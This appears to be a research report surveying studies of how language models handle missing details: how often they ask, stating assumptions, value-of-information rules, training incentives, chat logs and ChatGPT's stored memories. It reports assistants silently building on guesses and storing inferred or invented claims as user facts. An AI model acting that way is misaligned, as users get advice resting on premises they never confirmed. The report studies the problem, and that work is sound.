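The tenant's assistant would have had nothing to correct if it had asked about the lease before giving advice. When a detail is missing, a model can ask for it ("Did you sign for a fixed term?"), state an assumption and carry on ("I'm assuming you rent month to month, and a fixed term would change this advice"), or answer as though nothing were missing.

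Asking the user about a guess keeps it from becoming a premise. If the model instead states the guess clearly as an assumption, it still builds on it, but the user has a fair chance to object, so their silence is better evidence that they agree.

### How often models ask

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected questions that three junior researchers had asked one of these agents and then reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information, such as a time period, a technical term or the kind of answer the person wanted. Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks.

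The table shows how the agents responded when the questions had lost all of these details at once. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

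When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked more than 9.5% of the time.

On one benchmark, omitting all the details cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the agents were scored against the original question, which they never saw. One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. But the agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem.

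Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four comparisons, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The agents may have stated assumptions mostly when the gap was serious, so this doesn't mean that stating them makes reports worse. The main reason to state an assumption is to let someone correct it if it's wrong, but nobody could do that here because the test ended with the report.

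The set-up probably discouraged questions too. None of the agents had a tool for asking the user anything, and their instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete.

Models asked more often in a test with short factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or refused to answer 33.7% of the time, with little difference between models. About 4% of the time they answered but stated their assumption or mentioned the missing context, and about 62% of the time they answered without doing either.

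When the models did answer an incomplete question, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They used hedges like "I think" in only 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The models may have asked more often here because "this chief" obviously refers to someone the message hasn't named. A question about tranexamic acid still makes sense if it leaves out the surgery. The tenant's opening message also makes sense without the lease type, so the lower rates of asking are probably a better guide to what the assistant would do.

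### Whether models notice the gap

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have failed to detect that information was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases by having ten models answer a set of questions and, separately, judge whether each question was ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

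Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When they had to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made their answers more accurate but made them ask even less often.

These judgements are weaker evidence than they seem that the models notice ambiguity without asking about it. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would get every ambiguous question right without having noticed anything. A model that looks for ambiguity when asked to may not do so when it simply has to answer. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had instructions to answer directly.

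Researchers can avoid asking the model by looking at its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran models on questions that were either answerable or not, such as maths problems with a quantity missing. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations $h$ how likely it is that the question can't be answered:

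$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new questions from the dataset they were trained on, probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on average, depending on the model. Probes trained on one set of maths problems also worked on another, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97.

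Probes trained on single questions did much worse on conversations. The researchers built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn, much like the sharded conversations of Laban and colleagues, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models tested, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55, so some ranked the turns backwards. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe indicated that the user had said enough before they had, typically by one or two turns.

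New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only how far through the conversation each turn came did just as well, since users have usually said enough by the end. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged about 0.8, as did a classifier that used only word counts from the user's messages. The activations therefore contain information about whether something is missing, but perhaps no more than the words themselves do.

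The researchers also used the probe to decide when a model should ask. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. Asking when the probe signaled significantly improved final results for only two of the four models, and it made Qwen3.5 significantly worse. Even with a perfect detector, Qwen3.5 finished 72.1% of conversations successfully, compared with 76.4% when nobody told it to ask. The models seem to have struggled mainly to use the answers they got. Having the model restate everything the user had said before its final answer worked at least as well as the probe for all four models.

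These conversations succeeded about as often with a premature answer as without one, because the models usually revised the answer. Laban and colleagues, by contrast, found that early attempts went with lower scores. The result here is another reason to doubt that the early attempts themselves caused all of that difference in scores.

The evidence doesn't support a single explanation. Models often recognise ambiguity when asked to, and a probe can often detect that a detail is missing, but neither result shows that a model takes the gap into account while writing an answer. A more direct test would be to alter the activations and see whether the model then asks more or fewer questions, which Kamiński and colleagues didn't do.

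### When a question is worth asking

Even a model that notices every gap shouldn't ask about all of them. Suppose its guess has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong guess would cost the user $L$, and a question costs $c$ in time and annoyance. If the answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

Suppose a guess is 80% likely to be right, asking a question carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of $L$. If $L$ is 3, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.6, so the model should guess. If $L$ is 15, the expected penalty is 3, so it should ask. The two options are equally good when $L$ is 5.

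This is a simple case of a general rule from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the general version to AI agents. The agent works out how well its best action would do now, then how well its best action would do on average after hearing each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$:

$$\text{NetVoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid y)\right] - \max_a \text{EU}(a) - c.$$

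$\text{EU}(a)$ is the expected benefit of action $a$. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts without asking. This version also covers answers that only partly settle the matter, and it gives no value to a question whose answer wouldn't change what the agent does. For example, when the tenant asked about the deposit, the advice was much the same for either kind of lease, so asking which kind it was would have had little or no value.

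*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason similarly, asking a clarifying question when their best available action could turn out much worse than the action they would choose with full information.

The loss $L$ tends to grow during a conversation. Suppose the wrong lease type adds 3 to the tenant's loss for every answer that depends on it. With one such answer, the expected loss is 0.6 and guessing is fine. With two, it is 1.2, which exceeds the loss from asking a question. With five, $L$ is 15 and the expected loss is 3. But an assistant that considers only the answer it is about to write will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 each time and never ask.

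Asking late can also be worse than never asking. An assistant that asks before writing the first of the five answers loses 1. If it asks only after writing four, and those four can't be salvaged if they're wrong, it loses 1 for asking and has a 20% chance of having already lost 12, so its expected loss is 3.4. If it never asks, its expected loss is 3.

Some losses build up less evenly. A draft letter is easy to change, but once the tenant has sent it and offered to leave, the offer may be hard to take back. Asking just before that step would still have been worthwhile, however late it came in the conversation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites a finding by Gulati and colleagues that the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and when the answer arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that several theories of how agents should ask also predict this.

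The same arithmetic shows when stating an assumption is enough. If the user has probability $d$ of noticing and correcting a wrong assumption in time, the expected loss falls to $(1-p)(1-d)L$. With a loss of 15 and a 90% chance of a correction, the expected loss is 0.3, so stating the assumption is better than asking. If the chance of a correction is 30%, perhaps because the assumption is in the fourth paragraph of the reply, the expected loss is 2.1 and the assistant should ask.

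All of this depends on the model estimating $p$ reasonably well. If it estimates a 95% chance that its guess is right when the true figure is 80%, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.75 rather than 3 and guess even when the stakes are high. The similar hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues found don't show what probabilities the models assigned, but they give little reason to expect good estimates.

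The drawback of asking also varies between tests. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, several tasks share one person's attention, so a question about one leaves less time for the others, although the agent can keep working while it waits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalises messages only beyond a word limit, and increasingly as they get longer, which favours short questions.

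### Asking too much, too little or badly

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from long tasks in office work, programming and software tool use, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Being able to ask helped a lot. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every tool-use task. With details missing, it did so on 47% of them, rising to 78% when it could ask questions.

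The tool also seems to have made models ask much more often. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark, while the newer GPT-5.4 asked at most 18.1% of the time in the tests by Wen and colleagues. The tasks were different, but a gap this large suggests that how often a model asks depends heavily on its instructions and tools.

GPT-5.2 often asked more than it needed to. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem, with too little clarification in 31% of the attempts in which it asked something. It asked nothing on the programming tasks, where asking raised GPT-5.2's success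 rate from 69% to 91%.

The most common fault was poor wording, mainly questions that combined several requests. For example, an assistant might ask a tenant in one sentence when the lease started, whether it has a fixed term and whether the rent is up to date. A tenant who replies "yes, all paid" has answered only the last part, but the assistant could easily proceed as if all three had been answered.

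Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when it was told that the user was busy. Pu and colleagues told it either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Its progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the extra questions helped overall, though each brought a smaller benefit.

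Badly timed questions can hurt a model's performance. When Kamiński and colleagues had four models ask questions at random moments, all four did worse than when they weren't told to ask. A version that kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal did better than the ordinary models in every case, although a real assistant wouldn't know when it had reached that point.

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game in which an architect, who can see the target structure, gives instructions to a builder. The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous references. Often they didn't need to, as when "that's perfect" could have meant the last block or the whole structure. They did ask about the task, for example "both sides or just this one?",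 and they often checked their work afterwards by asking "like that?"

The language models tended to do the opposite, asking more about ambiguous references and less about the task. This was sometimes an improvement. When one architect said "now the same thing on the other side", the human builder guessed wrong and later had to do a lot of rebuilding. Given the same instruction, a model asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane. Models also asked more questions, and more relevant ones, when they reasoned before replying. Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the models they tested might have asked more often if allowed to reason more.

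Human habits may not be the right target for a chatbot, though. The architect can see a misplaced block immediately and tell the builder to move it, so a wrong guess is easy to correct. The tenant can't see the assistant's assumptions in the same way, and "like that?" at the end of a long letter might not prompt them to check the lease type.

### Why training may reward immediate answers

Developers often train models on people's preferences. A rater compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Suppose one reply to the tenant's opening message gives full advice for a month-to-month tenancy, and the other only asks about the lease. The rater isn't the tenant and can't tell that the advice is for the wrong kind of lease, so the advice will probably look more helpful than the question.

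Su and Cardie suggest that rewards like this explain why models recognise ambiguity but don't mention it, though they didn't test the idea. Scoring by accuracy creates a similar incentive, because if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a question earns none, a model with any chance of guessing right should guess. Even in research on clarification, raters can treat questions as errors. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues at first marked many requests for missing information as wrong answers, and the team had to relabel 247 requests and refusals before analysing the results.

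One remedy is to judge a reply by what happens next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses preferences that cover two turns, so that a question can get credit for the answer it leads to. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a guess is right 80% of the time, so guessing scores 0.8 on average. A question that always leads to a right answer scores 0 if the rater sees only the question, but 0.9 if the rater also sees the answer and deducts 0.1 for the delay. In tests on question answering, training on two-turn preferences worked better than training on ordinary single-turn ones, and it could also teach models to decide when a question was needed.

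*CollabLLM* (2025) looks further ahead. A simulated user continues the conversation after each candidate reply, and the training scores the reply by how well the whole conversation goes. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $m_j$, $t^f_j$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g)\right],$$

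where $R^*$ scores a complete conversation. A reply that rests on a wrong guess can therefore lose reward for trouble it causes several turns later, which is how the cost of the tenant's lease type grew.

This approach could also help with the difficulty that Kamiński and colleagues found, because a model earns the reward only if it uses the user's answer well. But what it learns will depend on the simulated user. If that user always knows the answer and never minds being asked, training will understate how much questions burden real users, and the model may learn to ask too many.

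### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The February 2025 version included a guideline called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," according to thezvi's list of its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines have the lowest level of authority in the spec, below instructions from developers and users.

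In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This resembles the cost rule, since whether the assistant should ask depends on what it is about to do.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the spec on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI also describes the spec as partly a target that its models may not yet meet, so if a model rarely asks, that doesn't show that the policy has changed.

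Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. This approach relies more on the model to judge when a guess is safe, so it is important that the model can estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong.

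## Records of real use: chat logs, stored memories and users' reactions

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they want their models to handle missing information. Researchers have studied what happens with ordinary users by examining chat logs and the notes that ChatGPT keeps about people, and by asking users what they think of a model's conclusions about them.

### Who does the work of grounding

An early sign that models skip this work came from a study of conversations between people. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 written conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then counted how often the person and GPT-3.5 each asked for clarification, asked a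 follow-up question, or sent a message that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

They report that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these acts, and conclude that models seem to assume common ground rather than build it. (The nine pairs of rates they publish, for three acts in three settings, give an average drop of about 73%.) The gap varied a lot. Teachers asked follow-up questions in 12.0% of their messages and the model in 11.6%, but people giving emotional support asked them in 27.9% and the model in 10.8%. People and the model both rarely asked for clarification. Teachers did so in 3.8% of messages and the model in 0.6%.

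Changing the prompt to encourage these acts made the model ask follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, well above the human rate. Its requests for clarification rose only from zero to 1.2%, and they didn't tend to come at the points where people had asked for clarification.

The conversations were real, but the model only wrote single messages that nobody answered. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined what users do after a chatbot replies. The study used logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, it used MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well.

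| Share of turns | Users with a chatbot | Chatbots | Users with a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the assistant or restating a request | 23% | – | 7% | – |
| Clarifying | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Answering more than the user asked | – | 45% | – | 5% |

Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. With a human assistant, they asked only 1.7 times as many.

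The paper's summary describes models as three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, but this compares chatbots with their own users. People playing assistants asked for clarification just as rarely as the chatbots, in 2% of turns, but their users seldom had to correct them. A low rate of clarifying questions is more worrying when users keep having to correct the assistant's guesses. The tasks in the three datasets also differed, which the researchers say makes direct comparison difficult.

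Users were more likely to correct or restate something if they had done so in the turn before. The chance rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat. A model that kept building on a wrong guess would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult request or a demanding user. Signs of success also tended to follow one another, which suggests that some conversations are easier than others.

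Some users gave up on a conversation and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. Starting again may be a good strategy, since models that failed in sharded conversations could often have succeeded on a fresh attempt.

Some misunderstandings start with the user's request. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would go on to correct something, clarify or ask for more. Its predictions scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, so the message helps slightly in predicting what will go wrong. They then collected 1,740 messages for which the model's predictions were confident, such as "I need to remove a heart", and tested whether other models asked a question when one seemed necessary. Seven models, all now old, asked in only 2%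 of the cases that seemed to need a question, and correctly didn't ask in 96% of the others.

With the predictor signaling when to ask, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 54% right overall, compared with 27% for the best model without that help. But predictors of the same kind were also used to select the test messages, so some of this gain may come from agreement between the predictors.

### Mistakes that users don't mention

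Corrections reveal only the mistakes that users notice and choose to point out. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The labels indicated a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, the user still gave no sign in half of the failures.

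One of the labels, "silent assumption", is close to the subject of this report. To see whether newer models did better, Potts and Sudhof had them answer 2,000 of the single messages. The label applied to 15.8% of the original replies and 10.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A related label, for answering without clarifying, fell from 39.5% to 21.7%. These drops may well be real, but the AI annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance on either label, so the percentages aren't reliable.

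Researchers can find hidden dissatisfaction more directly by asking users about it. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about tasks they chose themselves. As they chatted, participants privately noted why they sent a message or what they thought of a reply. Most reactions were positive, but the notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

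In one of these chats, a user said they were 180 cm tall and weighed 110 kg, and asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant inferred that they probably wanted to lose fat and keep or gain muscle. It provided the plan and added nutrition advice with a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories a day. In their next message, the user asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories.

The user privately complained that they hadn't asked for nutrition advice and only wanted a weight-loss workout. So the assistant had guessed the user's goal correctly, although nothing the user typed in the chat had confirmed it. Anyone reading the chat would think the user had welcomed the nutrition advice, since they had taken a number from it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also predicted satisfaction when it had to guess the user's reaction. The user's next message was what Clark and Schaefer would call a relevant next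 contribution, but it was poor evidence of what the user thought of the reply.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more critical than usual because they had to write down their thoughts. That could inflate the number of complaints in the notes, but it doesn't explain why participants left so many of them out of their messages.

### How much of a request lies in earlier messages

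A model that read only the latest message would avoid old guesses, but it would also lose much of what the user has asked for. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured this loss in 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset. It used keyword rules to search each user message for nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location or a correction.

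In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, at least one kind of detail appeared in an earlier message but not in the last one. Among conversations with five or more user messages, the figures were 72.2% and 71.0%. In an invented example, a shopper asks for a light laptop for travel, sets a limit of $900, then rejects one suggestion and asks "Which is better?" To answer that last message, an assistant needs the requirements and the budget from the first two.

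The study also partly supports the sharded conversations that Laban and colleagues used. About one in five follow-up messages added a new kind of detail, so real users do reveal their requirements gradually. They seem to do so more slowly than the simulated user, who usually revealed something new every turn. However, the keyword rules will have missed many details.

Tannenbaum used only the users' messages, so the study can't show where a detail came from. A shopper who writes "under $900" may have had that limit all along or picked it up from the assistant's previous reply. The rules also can't establish whether an early requirement still applied at the end. The study didn't measure how much a model's answer depends on the earlier messages. Other researchers have begun to test this by deleting the assistant's turns from logged chats.

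### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data from 80 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used it for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. They had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU law that gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and donated it for research. The data contained 2,050 stored memories, belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request in the preceding message, such as "remember" or "note that".

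GPT-4o then rated on a five-point scale how well each memory followed from what the user had written. The table combines the top two ratings, and the examples come from the study.

| Rating | Share of memories | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asked for help with questions for a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
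| Logically inferred | 14% | Asked for cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | Asked for bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Asked for a cover letter and attached a file | The user's name |

About 470 memories went beyond what the user had said, and about 185 of those had weak support or none. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

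The ratings can be too low or too high. GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files, so the name it rated as unsupported may have come from the file the user attached. It could see the user's earlier memories, so an old guess could count as evidence for a new one. This probably didn't raise the scores much. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 when GPT-4o saw only the user's messages from the same conversation.

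Dash and colleagues also give a higher figure, describing 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said. That figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, and a bad inference can score well on it. The memory about Nirvana, for example, takes its most important word from the user's request.

One of the weakly supported memories seems to be an assistant's idea stored as a fact. A user asked ChatGPT to give someone, probably a fictional character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. The resulting memory is that the person is now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message doesn't mention that job, so ChatGPT probably invented it. The published example doesn't show whether the user liked the idea.

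The audit covers memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time during a chat. OpenAI's newer background process may produce more inferences or fewer.

### Support is not confirmation

An inference can follow from a chat even if the user never confirmed it. Suppose a tenant mentions paying rent on the first of every month but doesn't say how long the rental agreement lasts. A judge could reasonably rate the note "rents month-to-month" as logically inferred, especially if the judge knew about California's legal presumption. But the tenant hasn't confirmed the note, and it is false if they signed a one-year lease.

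If the assistant had asked and the tenant had said yes, the note would be confirmed but could still be false. The audit tested only whether the chats supported the stored memories. The 65 people weren't asked whether the memories about them were true, or whether they had ever agreed to them. Controlled tests of false common ground can at least establish whether the user agreed, because researchers write the conversation themselves.

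Even the 77% of memories that restate a user's words aren't necessarily true of the user, because people paste in other people's documents, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of friends.

### What people say about inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate inferences about themselves. The users uploaded their chat histories to a research tool, which used a language model to infer their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each user rated about twelve inferences, making 215 in total. Users chose half of the inferences because these stood out to them, and the tool filled the other half with the most sensitive of those remaining.

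The participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and about 16% as inaccurate. The 77% matches the figure from the memory audit, but the two measure different things, because here the participants judged inferences about themselves. The sample favoured striking and sensitive inferences, and ChatGPT's own memory didn't produce them, so the 16% isn't a general error rate for chatbots. People may also agree too readily with vague statements about their personality.

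Most participants were more curious than upset, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the tool recorded it as a habit. A third had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Each inference had some basis in the chats, so an audit that checked only for such a basis might have missed these errors.

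Participants were most willing to accept inferences that were accurate, useful and unsurprising. They were more comfortable with ChatGPT using inferences about their interests than about their relationships. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, but didn't think 23 of those were worth the system knowing. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about their family.

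Participants wanted to correct false inferences, and one wished they could just reply "chat, you're wrong". When an inference was true but private, some were happy for ChatGPT to keep it as long as nobody else could use it. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for use by the AI company, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Some also wanted inferences from a single task to expire when it ended. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing people each new inference along with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the system uses it.

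Many users may not know there is anything to correct. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young and well educated, about ChatGPT's memory feature. Several thought that memory lasted only for one conversation. One wasn't sure that ChatGPT had a memory, and another had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it. So if a wrong note about someone's lease stays in memory for a year, that is almost no evidence that they agree with it.

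These participants described what they would want in general, because they weren't shown any inferences about themselves. They asked to be told what the system had inferred and to be able to delete it. One wanted to see how confident the system was in each inference, and another wanted a warning before a new memory replaced an old one. A third complained that ChatGPT shows when it updates a memory but not which memories it uses in an answer. For a tenant, seeing which memories were used matters most of these, because they would be more likely to notice a wrong lease type beside a letter that relied on it than in a list of settings.

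Zhang and colleagues propose that systems keep new memories pending until the user approves them, and treat their own conclusions as hypotheses. They also warn that more control means more work for the user. Each study had only 18 participants, so the interviews show what kinds of control people want, but not how many people want them or would bother to use them.

### Tracing bad advice back to a guess

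The clearest case would be a transcript in which the assistant guesses something about the user, relies on that guess several turns later and gives bad advice as a result. None of the records described here shows all three steps.

Some chat logs show part of this process. In another *ThoughtTrace* chat, a student struggling to manage their time wrote that they slept "from 12 till 4.30" and took a nap after university. The assistant asked whether this meant midnight to 4:30 a.m. Without waiting for an answer, it said that if so, the root of the problem was that the student was getting four and a half hours of sleep, and it wrote a new daily schedule with an earlier bedtime. The student brought up a different problem instead of answering. The assistant had based the schedule on its reading of one sentence, though that reading may have been right. The published extract stops before the assistant's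 next reply, so it doesn't show whether the assistant went on to treat its guess as fact.

In the clustering code that Huang and colleagues describe, an earlier reply caused a later error, but because a software setting carried over, not a guess about the user. One user whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that ChatGPT kept changing code to fit the first requirement they had given, until they started over in a new environment. But that requirement came from the user, and there is no transcript to check.

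Such cases are hard to find in logs, which rarely contain the user's true situation. A reader can spot the mistake about the tenant's lease only if the tenant mentions the one-year term, and mentioning it would probably have prevented the harm. So the easiest cases to find are those in which the user noticed the mistake.

Users who are badly served may also disappear from the record. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) raises this problem with WildChat, where some people repeatedly asked the model to read web pages that it couldn't open. Someone whose request visibly fails may stop using the chatbot, while someone who gets a made-up answer has more reason to come back. The tenant who gives up a good legal position because of the letter might just move out without returning to the chat, so the log would end with the letter.

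Researchers could partly solve this problem by collecting facts about users separately and not showing those facts to the model. *ThoughtTrace* already includes each participant's age, education and occupation, which researchers could compare with what the models assumed. But a questionnaire written in advance is unlikely to cover details as specific as the length of someone's lease.

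## Controlled tests of what memory systems preserve

Researchers can write a conversation in which the user either accepts or ignores a proposal, feed it to a memory system, and check whether a model still treats an accepted proposal differently from an ignored one weeks later.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

A memory system writes notes from a conversation, retrieves some of them when the user returns, and passes them to a model, which acts on them. Chen and colleagues, who tested the agents Hermes and OpenJarvis, represent the process as

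$$H \xrightarrow{\text{write}} M \xrightarrow{\text{retrieve}} \widetilde{M} \xrightarrow{\text{act}} \hat{a},$$

where $H$ is the history of conversations, $M$ is the stored notes, $\widetilde{M}$ is what the system retrieves for a new request, and $\hat{a}$ is the action.

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant "You're probably on a month-to-month lease", and the tenant asks about the deposit without addressing the guess. If the system saves the note "User is on a month-to-month lease", it loses both the doubt and the fact that the claim came from the assistant. A system that stores every message word for word keeps both, but its search might return only a later message that begins "since you are on a month-to-month lease", which leaves out the doubt. Even if the model receives a note that the assistant guessed the lease type and the tenant never confirmed it, the model may still write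 the letter as though the guess were a fact.

### Proposals that users accepted or ignored

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for what they call Grounding Awareness, the ability to distinguish what an assistant proposed from what the user agreed to. In one scenario, the user has an invitation to a friend's open house. The assistant offers to accept it, and says that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The conversation then continues in one of five ways:

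| Variant | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The user says to make that the default |
| Ignored | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans |
| Restricted | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class |
| Revised | The user agrees, then later tells the assistant to ask before replying |
| Absent | The assistant never makes the proposal |

Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent should accept without asking only if the user made that the default.

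There are 160 such scenarios: 80 about preferences, 40 about tasks the user might delegate, and 40 about conventions for working together. They are divided among ten invented users, each with a history of 18 sessions over about two to five months. Each history has five versions, so that every scenario appears once in every variant. This gives 50 histories and 800 test instances.

The main score, *sensitivity*, compares the accepted and ignored variants of the same scenario. If $s(x)$ is 1 when the agent acts correctly and 0 otherwise, then

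$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} s(x_i^{\text{accepted}})\, s(x_i^{\text{ignored}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs in which the two variants call for different actions. An agent that always acts gets every ignored case wrong, and one that always asks gets every accepted case wrong, so both score 0. An agent that tossed a coin each time would score about 0.25, because it would get both cases right in a quarter of the pairs.

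The researchers tested four memory systems. Mem0 and LangMem extract facts and preferences from conversations, A-Mem stores exchanges as linked notes, and MemOS is a larger system for managing long-term memory. They also tested agents with no memory and agents that received the whole history.

| Model | No memory | Whole history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
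| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
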